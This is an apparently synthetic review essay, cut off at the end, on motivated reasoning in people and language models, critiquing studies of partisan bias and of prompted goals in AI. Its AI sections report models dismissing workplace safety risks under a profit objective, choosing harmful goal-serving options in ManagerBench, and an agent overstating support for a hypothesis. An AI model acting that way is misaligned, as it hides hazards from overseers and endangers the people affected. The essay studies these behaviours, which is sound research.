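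In an older experiment, children knew what share of the cards in a pack had pictures, which fixed the relevant belief directly. Marks (1951) asked them whether they expected to draw a picture card, and more of them said yes when it would win them a point than when it would lose them one. Kunda suggests, however, that the wish may have changed only what the children were willing to bet on, not their estimates. People who agree that something has a 60% chance can still disagree about whether to call it likely.

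Random assignment also doesn't show whether a goal makes people think one-sidedly or just harder, as with the mock lawyers in the taxi experiment. Kunda's same-rule test could separate the two by checking whether people drop a rule once it stops helping them. A researcher could have everyone play the green company's lawyer and randomly assign each person a city with few or many green cabs. Lawyers who were only thinking harder would use the base rate in both cities, while those who chose rules to suit their goal would use it only where green cabs were rare.

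The same-rule test isn't much use without random assignment, though. The students in Lord and colleagues' study applied their rules selectively, complaining about small samples mainly when they disliked the result. But the second reader in the worked example would have good reason to do the same. She thinks the supporting study is probably flawed, so it makes sense for her to spend her time looking for the flaw there.

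### Political beliefs

Researchers can't randomly assign people to be Republicans, and they mostly want to study the political loyalties people already have. Druckman and McGrath (2018), in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation*, argue that this leaves the field with an "observational equivalence problem". People who want to protect a belief and people who sincerely trust different sources will often behave the same way, so the usual data can't distinguish them.

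In an experiment by Bolsen and Druckman, people read that scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. The message increased belief in human-caused climate change among Democrats and less knowledgeable Republicans, but not among knowledgeable Republicans. The knowledgeable Republicans may have been protecting a belief that mattered to them, or they may have already distrusted climate scientists and given the message the weight they thought it deserved.

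Druckman and McGrath extend the argument to people who move away from a message. In an experiment by Zhou, Republicans read one of eight messages calling for more government action on climate change. None of the messages increased support, and three reduced it. A Republican who thinks a speaker is well informed but addressing people with opposite interests could reasonably do the reverse of what the speaker recommends. This explanation is easier to believe when the speaker is a Democrat, but Zhou attributed some messages to a Democratic former congressman and others to a Republican one, and it is hard to see why Republicans would draw the same inference about the Republican.

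Druckman and McGrath claim only that there is little clear evidence on whether motivated reasoning is rare. If anything, they understate the difficulty of detecting it. By their definition, a person with an accuracy goal may let her general trust in scientists affect how she rates a climate study, but she may not let her belief about climate change affect her rating. The two readers above break that condition even though they are only following Bayes' rule. The fact that the disputed belief affects someone's ratings is therefore not enough to show that she has a directional goal.

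Druckman and McGrath would like to see more experiments that manipulate goals, and they describe one by Bolsen and colleagues about a US energy law passed in 2007. Some participants were prompted to justify their party affiliation, some were prompted to justify their position on the law, and some got no prompt. Participants in the first and third groups supported the law when their own party endorsed it and opposed the same law when the other party did. Party endorsements had no such effect on people who had to justify their position on the law. Druckman and McGrath worry that the party prompt may have encouraged cheerleading, meaning that people gave answers that made their side look good without believing them.

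Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) criticize the standard designs in political research on similar grounds. When researchers reverse a study's conclusion, they change both whether a partisan would like it to be true and whether it fits what she already believes, so either could explain a difference in her ratings. However, Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, quote them as saying that their criticism does "not imply that reasoning is unaffected by motivation".

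Some researchers have replied by measuring beliefs and wishes separately. In a study by Celniker and Ditto (2024), which Hutmacher and colleagues describe, participants said whether they thought a policy worked and whether they supported it. They then judged the methods of a fictitious study of the policy, with only some of them knowing its results. Both the belief and the preference contributed to biased judgements. This is better evidence than a simple comparison of two parties, but Hutmacher and colleagues point out that the two measures may not be independent. Someone can report that a policy works because she wants it to, or want the policy because she thinks it works.

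### Thaler's news experiment

In *The Fake News Effect*, the economist Michael Thaler (2020) found a way to ask people about a source when their prior beliefs gave them no reason to trust or distrust it. Earlier experiments in economics had tested whether people revise their beliefs more after good news than after bad. Thaler lists three studies that found that they do and five that didn't. The news in those experiments was informative, so ordinary learning and people's general reluctance to revise their beliefs could hide the effect of a wish.

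Thaler's participants first answered a factual question. One question was what the US murder and manslaughter rate was in 2016, at the end of Barack Obama's presidency, given that it had been 54 per million in 2008. Participants gave the number they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low, which is the median of their beliefs. Each participant then read either that the true answer was greater than their guess or that it was less.

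The message came at random from either True News, which was always right, or Fake News, which was always wrong. Participants didn't know which, and had to estimate the chance that it was True News. More accurate estimates improved their odds of winning a $10 bonus.

Call a participant's initial probability of True News p. True News sends "greater" if the answer is above her guess, and Fake News sends it if the answer is below. By her own account, each of those has a probability of one half. So:

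P(True News, given "greater") = (p × ½) / (p × ½ + (1 − p) × ½) = p

The calculation for "less" is the same. Her guess already reflects how strongly she believes that crime went up, so neither message should change her trust in the source. Thaler finds, for each person, a claim that the person considers exactly 50% likely. In the worked example, a reader who gave the claim that probability would rate a supporting study and an opposing one equally reliable.

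To represent motivated reasoning, Thaler adds a term to Bayes' rule:

log-odds of True News = initial log-odds + weight of the evidence + φ × motive

Here φ is the person's susceptibility, which is zero for someone who follows Bayes' rule. The design also makes the weight of the evidence zero, so any difference between the two messages must come from the last term. A large difference could reflect either high susceptibility or a strong motive, and the design can't separate them because only their product affects the answer.

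Thaler ran the experiment online in June 2018. The main results come from 7,902 ratings of messages on nine political topics, made by 897 Americans who preferred one party to the other. On average, they thought a message was 9.1 percentage points more likely to be from True News if it favoured their party (roughly 62% against 53%). The standard error was 0.6 points, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The effect appeared on eight of the nine topics.

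Participants also judged messages about neutral questions, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States. They trusted messages that favoured their party about 4 points more than these neutral messages, and messages that went against it about 5 points less. In Thaler's estimates, the gap between the two widened with partisanship, from about 4 points for someone with almost no preference between the parties to about 14 points for someone who rated one party 100 and the other 0.

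More surprisingly, people trusted Fake News about 6 points more than True News on political topics, but did not favour it on neutral questions. The design would produce this result if people's wishes had already affected their guesses. Someone who guesses too high can get a "greater than your guess" message only from Fake News. If she guessed too high because she wanted a high answer, she will also be pleased to get that message.

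Thaler considers whether people without a wish could have produced these results. They might have misunderstood what a median is, but the effect was about the same when their guess lay exactly halfway between their upper and lower bounds. They might have thought that Fake News sends messages at random instead of always lying, but that wouldn't change the prediction. And if they were only cheering for their party, Thaler argues, they would have done that in their first guess and had no reason to go further. But when Thaler asked some participants for a second guess, they tended to revise their first one in their party's favour, apparently because they trusted the favourable messages more.

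One alternative is harder to dismiss. People may give a hasty first guess, then think about the question properly when the message appears and realize that their belief is closer to their party's view. They would then have good reason to trust messages that favoured their party, because their first guess wasn't their real median. Thaler replies that people spent about the same time on favourable messages (14.6 seconds) as on unfavourable ones (14.8 seconds). That is evidence against the idea that people dwell on good news, but not against the idea that everyone thinks a bit more on the second page and reaches a more partisan answer. The experiment can't show whether this extra thinking would itself be motivated.

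People can also break Bayes' rule without a wish. A Republican may be so used to hearing that crime is rising that the word "greater" sounds right to her, even though her guess already allows for rising crime. This habit of accepting familiar claims would produce much the same numbers as a wish would. It is a less natural explanation for Thaler's other finding that people gave more credit to messages saying they had done better on the quiz than they had guessed. Thaler later found that only men showed this bias systematically.

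The effect was smaller when Thaler repeated the experiment in July 2019 with 982 partisans. People trusted favourable messages 7.1 points more than unfavourable ones on questions with the original wording, but only 3.5 points more on the other political questions. The result held for climate change, racial discrimination, refugees and gun laws, but the difference was not statistically significant for crime under Obama, gender and media bias. So Thaler's method seems to detect a directional bias in people that ordinary Bayesian reasoning can't explain, but the bias is modest and depends on the topic.

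### Are better reasoners more biased?

If people use reasoning to defend their beliefs, those who reason well might defend them more successfully. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* by asking people to work out from data whether something had its claimed effect. The problem was difficult because the obvious answer can be wrong. For example, if 200 of 300 patients recovered with a cream and 90 of 100 recovered without it, more patients recovered with the cream, but a larger share recovered without it.

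Some participants saw data about a treatment for a skin rash. People with high numeracy, meaning the ability and disposition to use quantitative information, did much better on this version than others. Other participants saw the same numbers presented as results of a ban on guns. Their answers split along political lines and were less accurate. The split was larger among the most numerate people, although it should have been smaller if poor understanding had caused it. Kahan and colleagues concluded that people use their ability with numbers selectively, to protect the beliefs of the groups they identify with.

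The finding became famous, but several later studies failed to replicate it. Ballarini and Sloman reported failing to replicate it in a study of how to reduce bias. A guest post on Kahan's blog, published by the Cultural Cognition Project (2017), discussed whether their study was a convincing replication, and Kahan and Peters responded to such claims the same year. *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* lists four more studies, from 2020 to 2022, that did not find the effect. They include *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021), by Persson and colleagues, and *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample*, by Connor, Sullivan and colleagues, which used a modified version of the task.

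Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, then took concerns about the earlier replications into account and also found no association in a large probability sample of Americans. The original claim that numeracy generally makes political bias worse now looks doubtful.

The link between higher cognitive ability and more motivated reasoning may be limited to some topics. *Sorting Fact from Fiction* (2026) found that people with higher cognitive ability were better at telling true news from false, even when the correct answer contradicted their own position. On some topics, however, higher ability came with more motivated judgements, and these judgements tended to be more common on more complex topics. McPhetres, Bago and Pennycook found very little evidence of motivated reasoning across a range of contested scientific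 issues, and better reasoners in their work were broadly more likely to hold pro-science beliefs.

These failures are weaker evidence against motivated reasoning itself. If numerate and less numerate people were equally biased, numeracy would have no association with bias, but both groups would still be biased. A successful replication wouldn't have shown that anyone had a wish, either. A person who is confident that gun bans reduce crime has good reason to recheck a table that seems to show the opposite, just as she would recheck a bathroom scale that showed she had lost ten kilos overnight. If she is good with numbers, she is more likely to find a mistake in her first reading. She would then look more biased than a less numerate person with the same beliefs, even if she cared no more about the result.

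### Where wishes and beliefs mix

Hutmacher and colleagues think it most plausible that directional goals and prior beliefs both contribute to biased judgements, and they consider the work of separating the two contributions unfinished. This work is difficult partly because researchers often don't know what an unbiased answer would be. For example, a study of gun control has no correct rating on a seven-point scale and no correct number of flaws to find. Thaler's experiment is unusual because it has a definite unbiased answer.

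In memory and reading habits, even the direction of the bias can be unclear. People may avoid an opposing argument because they dislike it, or study it closely to rebut it, and researchers can interpret either as motivated. Hutmacher and colleagues therefore think the clearest case is how people evaluate evidence they are given. They also mention a proposal by Sommer and colleagues (2024) that a wish can influence which evidence someone looks at and how she interprets it, but may not affect how she then updates her belief. On that view, she changes her belief as her interpretation of the evidence requires.

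Scholars also disagree about whether it is a fault to judge unwelcome evidence more strictly. Some argue that a person who formed her views on good grounds can expect arguments against them to contain more mistakes, so it is rational for her to look harder for those mistakes. Others hold that the quality of a study's methods doesn't depend on its result, so people's ratings of the methods shouldn't either. Hutmacher and colleagues say that experiments can't settle this, because it is a question about how people ought to reason.

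The first position depends on where the prior belief came from. Someone may reach a probability of 0.2 after years of reading only what she liked, then apply Bayes' rule correctly to the next study. An experiment that takes her current beliefs as its starting point, as Thaler's does, will find no bias in her. In Thaler's data, differences in how much more participants trusted pro-Republican than pro-Democratic messages accounted for 13% of the variation in how Republican-leaning their initial guesses were, compared with 7% for age, education, income and other non-political characteristics together. Thaler interprets this as a sign that some of those initial beliefs came from earlier motivated reasoning. That may well be right, but the correlation would also appear if people had first come to believe what their party says for ordinary reasons, and only later come to want it to be true.

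## Does a goal in the prompt bend a model's judgement?

Researchers can test whether a goal affects a model's judgement by comparing its answers with and without a sentence in the prompt that gives it the goal. The weights stay the same, so the model has the same prior beliefs in both cases. This removes the main difficulty with the human studies, where people who wanted different answers usually also had different prior beliefs. But the added sentence may also contain information about the situation, and the model may change its answer because of that information rather than the goal.

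Two studies from 2026 used this method and reached opposite conclusions. In one, So found that a profit objective led models to dismiss more safety risks, and described the parallel with human motivated reasoning as exact. In the other, *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Neeley Pate of the University of Rochester and colleagues gave models the prompts that bias people's political opinions and found that the models didn't reproduce the human pattern.

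### A profit objective and an ambiguous report

In each of So's trials, a model read one document from a fictional maker of cleaning products, in which an in-house expert gave a reassuring interpretation of a worrying sign. In one, safety incidents rose from one to two to four over three quarters, and the safety coordinator pointed out that four was still below the five that would trigger a report to the board. In another, the third shift worked 20% of the hours but had seven of the twelve near misses. That shift also had many new hires and only one supervisor for every 19 workers, but the plant's safety manager attributed the high count to its good reporting habits. In the last, a bathroom cleaner's mean irritation score was exactly at the threshold for a stronger warning, but the regulatory manager preferred the median, which was slightly lower.

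One version of the prompt gave no objective. A second gave the model the primary objective of maximizing profitability and defined good judgement as "neither escalating routine variance nor failing to surface material risks". A third also listed the costs of both kinds of mistake. The experiment ran each combination of eight models, three documents and three prompt versions 50 times, for a total of 3,600 trials. A panel of three language models, including one of the eight tested, then classified each response as flagging the concern, staying neutral or dismissing it.

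The profit objective raised dismissals by 6.8 percentage points, and the version that listed costs raised them by 5.4. Models recommended telling the board in 74.4% of trials without an objective, 60.5% with the profit objective and 66.0% with the listed costs. With an objective, they also rated the risks as less severe and sometimes chose "low", which they almost never did without one (0.3%). The scoring seems sound. The effect was nearly the same when the judges couldn't see the models' reasoning, and the judges agreed with two human coders about as well as the coders agreed with each other.

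The effect varied widely between models. Dismissals rose by 20.7 points for OpenAI's o4-mini and by more than 15 for xAI's Grok 3 Mini. DeepSeek-R1 shifted by about 12 points, but only when the prompt didn't list costs, while ERNIE 4.5 and Seed 1.6 shifted mainly when it did list them. Qwen3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 hardly shifted. These differences also weaken the statistical evidence. The p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if the objective had no effect, is below 0.001 when the analysis treats every trial as independent. When the analysis accounts for trials being grouped by model, with eight models in total, the p-value is 0.031 or 0.060, depending on the other adjustments. The effect is clear for a few models but less certain for language models in general.

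The profit objective also raised dismissals outside cleaning products, from 53.8% to 65.8% in a test of four models on new documents from five other industries. Dismissals rose in every industry, but the increase was statistically significant only in telecoms and merger advice.

More than 99% of the chains of thought acknowledged the risk, so the models hadn't overlooked it. The profit objective changed how they used financial arguments. Without an objective, 56.0% of the chains used such arguments in favour of raising the alarm and 24.2% used them to dismiss the risk. With the profit objective, the figures were 46.1% and 36.1%. This looks a lot like motivated reasoning, since the models more often used the same kind of argument for the opposite purpose. However, a model may settle on dismissing the risk before it writes its arguments, and we can't tell from these counts whether the arguments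 led to the conclusion or only accompanied it.

In a small follow-up, So set o4-mini to reason at greater length, and the effect of the profit objective fell from about 20 points to 3. With only ten runs per condition, this result may not replicate. Ditto and colleagues found that people became less critical of bad news when distracted. If So's result holds, it is nearly the reverse, since o4-mini may have been more biased when it reasoned less.

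### Is the direction of the objective the cause?

So argues that models shift because the objective points in a particular direction. To test this, another follow-up with four models removed the wording about routine variance and material risks and changed only the objective. So describes nine objectives and reports results for eight:

| Objective | Change in dismissals (percentage points) | p-value |
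|---|---|---|
| Maximize efficiency | +9.7 | 0.003 |
| Maximize growth | +9.7 | 0.003 |
| Profit | +8.3 | 0.011 |
| Sound business judgment | +7.2 | 0.027 |
| Stakeholder aligned | +6.4 | 0.051 |
| Profit plus safety | +6.4 | 0.051 |
| Reasonable diligence | +6.1 | 0.062 |
| Safety only | +0.6 | 0.93 |

So's argument depends mostly on the last row. If any forceful objective made models more dismissive, the safety objective should have done so too. But a profit objective pushes dismissals above the baseline, so if direction is the cause, the safety objective should have pushed them below it, and it didn't.

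Dismissals may have had little room to fall. In the main experiment, models apparently dismissed the risk about 18% of the time without an objective, because So reports an odds ratio of 1.51 for the 6.8-point rise:

(0.248 / 0.752) / (0.18 / 0.82) ≈ 1.5

A baseline of about 76% would fit the same ratio, but that is hard to reconcile with models recommending in 74.4% of trials that the board be told. According to So, dismissals of the bathroom-cleaner document were also close to their ceiling whatever the prompt, which suggests that this document accounted for most of the 18%. In that case, models rarely dismissed the other two documents, and a safety objective had little room to reduce those dismissals. A better test would measure how often models recommended telling the board, which could rise from 74.4%, or how often they dismissed the documents from other industries, which could fall from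 53.8%, but So reports neither for the safety objective.

The milder objectives are a bigger problem for the argument. "Sound business judgment" and "reasonable diligence" don't obviously favour either conclusion, and their names suggest they are closer to accuracy goals than to directional ones. Yet they moved models about as much as profit did, and so did an objective that included both safety and profit. The p-values imply a standard error of about 3.3 points for each difference, so the experiment can't distinguish any of these objectives from profit, or clearly distinguish the mildest of them from safety. A gap at least as large as the 5.5 points between diligence and safety would occur by chance roughly one time in ten.

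In So's classification, sound judgement and diligence are profit-serving objectives. Models might interpret them that way too, since business writing often uses such phrases when money is at stake. But perhaps any paragraph about running a business makes a model answer more like a manager who has seen many false alarms. In that case, the safety objective did have a directional effect, which cancelled out the general shift. Testing a neutral paragraph of the same length would help distinguish these explanations.

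### A changed belief or a changed threshold?

An objective could also change what a model recommends without changing what it believes about the risk. Suppose a model thinks there is a 15% chance that the near misses point to a serious hazard. It should tell the board if:

P(hazard) × cost of missing it > (1 − P(hazard)) × cost of a false alarm

If missing the hazard is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the model should speak up whenever the probability of a hazard is above 10%. If the profit objective leads it to think that false alarms are twice as bad for the company as it had assumed, the threshold rises to 2/11, or about 18%. A model that still puts the probability at 15% then keeps quiet, though it would have spoken up under the original threshold.

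In reply, So argues that a changed threshold would not have affected the severity ratings, which fell. On this account, the objective changes what models perceive as well as what they report. But the form offered only "high", "medium" and "low", and two people who agree about the chance of an accident can still disagree about whether to call the risk high. The form also didn't separate harm to people from impact on the business, as So concedes, and a company's objective is clearly relevant to the second. Models gave the rating in the same response as the recommendation, so a model that had decided not to raise the matter with the board might have picked a rating to match.

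For these reasons, So puts more weight on whether the model recommends telling the board, which doesn't depend on a severity scale. It does depend on what the board wants to hear about, though, and the objective is evidence of that. The recommendation matters most in practice, but it is a poor guide to whether a model's beliefs have changed.

Models can pursue a goal even when they recognize that doing so is harmful. In *ManagerBench*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2025) made models choose between an option that met a business target but harmed people and a safe option that missed the target. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the safe option 56% of the time. When the researchers added "Make sure that you achieve your goal. Nothing else matters", that fell to less than 1%. In a separate task, models rated which option was more harmful on a scale where 1 meant that the option serving the goal was much worse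 and 4 was neutral. Gemini averaged 1.46 and people averaged 2.14, so Gemini recognized the harm at least as clearly as people did. Simhi and colleagues conclude that the problem is the models' priorities, not their perception of harm. This doesn't refute So, whose documents were much more ambiguous, but it shows the value of asking about the risk separately, with the profit objective still in the prompt.

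Information alone can shift a model's judgement much further than the profit objective did. *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) gave identical financial data to three AI agents (models that can carry out a task in several steps) and asked whether it contained a genuine signal for timing investments. Some prompts included a sentence saying that earlier research had found such a signal, and others included one saying that timing was very unlikely to work. One agent, Opus, reached a positive conclusion 61% of the time after the encouraging sentence, 46% with no added sentence and 32% after the discouraging one. For another agent, Terra, the figures were 87%, 68% and 34%. Neither sentence gave the agents a reason to want a particular answer. The agents may have given earlier research too much weight, but an accuracy goal requires taking it into account.

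An offer of personal gain is closer to the goals people have, and in one experiment it had the opposite of the expected effect. Wang (2026), in *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?*, cast models as a senior associate at an audit firm who estimates amounts such as what a manufacturer should set aside for unpaid customer debts. After the model gave its estimate, someone called it too high or too low without offering new evidence. Across twelve model settings, models generally gave way to the partner in charge, a colleague and a reviewer from another firm, but in most settings they resisted the client's finance chief.

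In some versions, the partner hinted at a career benefit or the finance chief hinted at a job with the client. Models revised their estimates less in these versions and described the offer as a threat to their independence. They seem to have treated it as a reason to distrust whoever made it. A human auditor might react the same way to such an obvious inducement, so this result doesn't show that a subtler one would fail. But a model has little reason to be suspicious of a profit objective, which comes from the operator as part of the job description.

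A goal can also change a model's verdict without changing its analysis. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) told two coding agents to choose, from among defensible analyses, the result that best matched a hypothesis. One agent's statistical results stayed much the same, but it was more likely to declare that they supported the hypothesis. The instruction barely affected the other agent. The first agent was only following instructions, so this isn't motivated reasoning. But an experiment that recorded only its verdicts could easily have suggested that its whole analysis was biased.

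### Rerunning four political experiments

Pate and colleagues took four earlier experiments in which motives had changed people's opinions, and gave models the same information, prompts and questions that the 8,558 participants had received. In one, Bolsen and colleagues' study of the 2007 energy law, some people expected to have to justify their party affiliation. Another, about fracking and carbon nanotubes, politicized the scientific evidence for some participants. The other two varied how sharply the parties disagreed over policies such as oil drilling and tax cuts.

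Pate and colleagues call their ten models "base LLMs", by which they mean models without a persona, an identity that the prompt tells a model to adopt. "Base model" usually means one that has had only pre-training. Most of the ten were small or inexpensive, including GPT-4o mini, o3-mini, two versions of Claude Haiku and two Qwen models with seven or eight billion weights.

The researchers asked each model for at least 44 answers in every condition, or 3,574 in total. They then averaged the answers in each condition and compared the pattern with the human one using Kendall's tau. Leaving aside ties, the formula is:

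tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

A pair of conditions is in the same order if people and the model both supported the energy law more in the same condition. A tau of 1 means the model ranked all the conditions as people did, and a tau near 0 means its ranking was largely unrelated to theirs.

The models' average correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.42, and the model with the highest average had usable results in only one experiment. Three of the 22 individual correlations were positive and statistically significant. The largest was 0.53, for GPT-4o mini on the energy law.

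Ten models and four experiments would have produced 40 correlations, but 18 are missing because Pate and colleagues dropped a model from an experiment if more than 10% of its answers were missing in any condition. Instead of answering, some models replied that as an AI they had no opinion. Claude Haiku 4.5 was excluded from all four experiments, and only three models stayed in all of them. In the energy experiment, Claude 3 Haiku failed to respond only in the conditions that encouraged a directional goal, so the missing answers weren't random, and they fell in the conditions that matter most here.

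When the researchers asked five of the models to explain their reasoning before answering, far fewer answers were missing, but the models did not match people any better. This makes it less likely that the missing answers had concealed a human-like pattern.

Still, a low correlation doesn't show that the prompts had no effect. A model that reacted strongly to party endorsements, but in a different way from people, could score as low as one that ignored them. In the fracking and nanotube experiment, nearly all the models supported the technology in every condition, so there was little variation to compare with the human results. That experiment also had only twelve conditions, so even a correlation of 0.50 wasn't statistically significant. Pate and colleagues have good evidence that these models are poor substitutes for people in surveys of this kind, but much weaker evidence that a goal can't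 bias a model.

### Does a party cue need a partisan?

The two studies may not conflict. In So's study, the prompts gave models a goal, whereas the political experiments remind people of something they already care about. A warning that you will have to justify your party affiliation shouldn't have much effect if you don't have one. Where the original results differed by party, Pate and colleagues compared the models with Democrats, because earlier research had found that most models lean left. But a model can give left-leaning answers without wanting the left to be right.

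Pate and colleagues note that models in earlier work showed signs of motivated reasoning when given a political identity or a role in a legal case, so they gave some models profiles that included a party, an ideology and an income. The models' answers changed but still didn't match the human pattern, with every correlation below 0.24. However, the researchers used these profiles only in the fracking and nanotube experiment, which politicized the science and didn't vary party endorsements. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether a model with a party would follow that party's leaders.

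In *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?*, Yeste, Greco and colleagues (2026) had the model gpt-oss-20b judge 1,075 posts by Spanish politicians as 791 different personas, each with a short biography and a description of its values. Each persona saw the same text without an author and under the names of the Socialist leader Pedro Sánchez, the conservative Alberto Núñez Feijóo and the radical-right Santiago Abascal. The researchers separately asked for each persona's position on the left–right scale and never included it when the persona judged posts.

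On a scale from −1 to 1, Sánchez's name lowered support among left-wing personas by 0.05 and Abascal's by 0.29. Among right-wing personas, Feijóo's name lowered support by 0.05 and Sánchez's by 0.13. The personas mostly penalized their opponents without giving their own side much credit, which resembles how people react to party cues. On corruption, however, every group penalized every leader.

These results fit the idea that a party cue has an effect only when paired with an identity, but they come from a single model. They also don't show that the model wanted anything. The prompt asked it to do much the same as a novelist who predicts how a conservative character would react to a Socialist's speech without sharing the reaction. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) found that agents assigned opposing beliefs often drew opposing conclusions from the same data, but those agents may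 also have been predicting what someone with the assigned belief would conclude.

A model's judgement can also shift without an assigned identity. In *Geopolitical alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked four models without personas to rate two mundane proposals, a shared customs platform and a shared system for reporting cyber incidents. Each prompt named the United States, the European Union, China or Russia as a supporter of the proposal. GPT-5's average rating out of 100 was 80.5 with American support, 66.6 with Chinese support and 63.2 with Russian support. Gemini 2.5 Flash's average was 85.0 with American support and 36.2 with Russian support. Claude Sonnet also gave lower ratings to proposals that China or Russia supported.

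The models' explanations suggest that they treated the endorsement as evidence. They wrote that Western support made a proposal more credible, and that Chinese or Russian support raised worries about surveillance and data security. It is reasonable to wonder why Russia is backing a system in which countries report their cyber weaknesses, but a penalty of nearly 50 points for a customs platform is harder to justify. Druckman and McGrath described this problem in people, where distrust of a source and loyalty to a side produce the same answers.

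DeepSeek, the fourth model, gave proposals nearly the same rating whoever endorsed them when it answered with only a number. When Chupilkin also asked for a short justification, its average rating for proposals with Russian support fell by 33 points. Writing the justification may have changed the model's judgement rather than just explained it. Chupilkin ran each combination of proposal and endorser only ten times, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

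### Wishful thinking

A sports fan's loyalty makes a cleaner test than political cues because it carries almost no information about who will win, while political cues carry a lot about policies and the people behind them. Yongsatianchot and Marsella (2025), in *Investigating Motivated Inference in Large Language Models*, told models the probability of an event, such as a team winning or a hurricane hitting Florida, and asked them to estimate it. They varied whether the event would be good or bad for the character in the prompt. Since the prompt supplied the probability, any difference between a fan's estimate and a rival fan's estimate is hard to attribute to prior belief.

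The first experiment tested four models: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and DeepSeek V3. Only Claude and DeepSeek showed a clear bias in both directions, and only for sports when they played a named character. When the announced chance was 50%, Claude's average estimate was 66.5% as a devoted fan of the football team and 40.0% as a devoted fan of its rival. DeepSeek gave 62.5% and 33.0% for a match of quidditch, the game from the Harry Potter books. Without a character, the models stayed at 50%. In a game about drawing balls from an urn, the four models didn't become optimistic even when they played a character who stood to win $10,000.

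One of DeepSeek's results may be a simple mistake. When a team's announced chance of winning was 75%, DeepSeek, playing a fan of the other team, put that chance at 26% on average. That could be extreme wishful thinking, but the announced figure implies a 25% chance for the fan's own team, so the model may have answered for the wrong team.

In a second experiment, Yongsatianchot and Marsella used the urn again with more models and stronger prompts. Some prompts told the model to consider human biases and let the character's emotions guide it, and added that the character felt "really hopeful about the outcome". These prompts produced clear wishful thinking in three models. Claude Opus 3, for example, gave 65.7% when drawing a blue ball would win the money and 35.5% when it would lose it. But the prompts practically describe the bias the experiment tests for, so a model that shows it may just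 be playing the character as instructed.

The hopeful prompt also raised some models' estimates in a practice round with no money at stake. Taber and Lodge's frowning faces similarly affected people's thoughts about politics. A model that has just read the word "hopeful" may be more likely to write optimistically, whatever the character stands to gain. The emotional wording can therefore explain part of the effect, but it can't explain why the estimates reversed when the same ball lost money.

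### Newer models with no assigned goal

Most of the models in these experiments were small, or old by the end of 2026. In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, Yang (2026) tested four more recent models (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GLM-5.2) without giving them a persona or a preferred conclusion. In one task, an agent analysed 20,000 invented medical records to decide whether an exposure caused throat cancer. The numbers stayed the same, but the prompt called the exposure alcohol, Covid-19 vaccination or simply "exposure X". Other tasks attributed the same election data to the United States or Venezuela, and applied the same military forecast to China and Taiwan or Turkey and Cyprus.

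Yang had measured beforehand which claims each agent found more plausible. In all three areas, agents were most likely to accept a claim that matched their existing beliefs and least likely to accept one that contradicted them. The medical data contained a real harmful effect, so an agent that was reluctant to blame the vaccine misread the data, even though its doubts about vaccines causing cancer were reasonable. An agent should use those doubts to answer a question about vaccines in the real world, but not when a user only wants to know what the records show.

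Some agents also analysed the same data differently depending on the label, most clearly in the medical task. Yang considers this suggestive evidence of motivated reasoning, assuming that a Bayesian reasoner wouldn't change the analysis just because the result was unexpected. But a reasoner who cares only about accuracy may also check an improbable result more closely. These agents already leaned towards some conclusions before anyone gave them a goal. An experimenter who adds a profit objective to a question about a familiar product therefore needs to know which way the model leans without it, and whether the objective changes that lean or only gives the model another reason to follow it.

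## Can training leave a model with a conclusion to defend?

The leanings Yang found may just be beliefs the agents picked up in pre-training. But developers also reward models for some answers and not others, and enough of those rewards might leave a model with a conclusion that it then argues for.

Four things would count as evidence that training gave a model a goal. The model should favor a conclusion without being prompted to, because otherwise the prompt may have assigned the goal. It should still favor that conclusion when prompted to favor the opposite. The tendency should hold across tasks, so that a model trained to choose quick payoffs in questions about money also chooses them in questions about careers. And the tendency should reverse when developers start again from the same initial model and reward the opposite answer.

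Reversal is probably the most informative, because both versions of the model had the same pre-training, so beliefs from that stage can't explain a difference between them. But it doesn't rule out that the reward itself taught the model a belief, such as that quick payoffs are better for people, which would lead to much the same advice as a directional goal.

### Is "goal" the right word?

On a functional view, a model has a goal if something in it plays the role that a goal plays in a person. Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, asked five models to rate from 0 to 100 how motivated they were to do various tasks. The ratings were fairly stable when the researchers repeated the question. When the models had to choose between two tasks in separate sessions, they tended to pick the one they had rated higher. Telling them that a task was futile or meaningless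 made their work worse. Nahum and colleagues conclude that models behave as if they had motivation, but make no claim about inner experience.

A sceptic can accept all of these results, since a model that imitates people will rate explaining code higher than counting to a billion and choose accordingly. Calling a task pointless may also just make a half-hearted answer the most likely continuation.

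Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) set a stricter standard in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measuring how fully a model uses its abilities to achieve a goal. They compared how well models built towers of blocks with how well the models could have done, given their skill at each separate step. Most models fell short, often because they measured the blocks fewer times when measuring was only part of a larger job.

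Those goals came from the prompt, but Everitt and colleagues also distinguish habits from goal-directed behaviour, which matters for goals that come from training. A habit runs automatically and doesn't depend much on its outcome, whereas goal-directed behaviour does. Psychologists can separate the two by devaluing the outcome. For example, they might train a rat to press a lever for food, then feed it until it wants no more. If the rat keeps pressing, it is probably acting out of habit.

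It isn't obvious what to devalue when testing a language model. If a model recommends quick payoffs because it is trying to help the user, shrinking the quick payoff to almost nothing should change its advice. If training has merely made "take it now" a likely ending, the size of the payoff shouldn't matter much. But a model could also have the goal of recommending the quick option for its own sake, and changing the payoff wouldn't devalue that goal. So a devaluation test could more easily show that a model's advice depends on consequences than that the model has no goal.

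### Rewarding one choice and asking for the other

Howe and Carroll trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on two sets of just under 300 questions each, one about choosing between sooner and later payoffs and the other about choosing between safe and risky options. The risky option had the higher average payoff in some of the risk questions but not in others, so an adviser who cared only about accuracy would not have recommended the same option every time.

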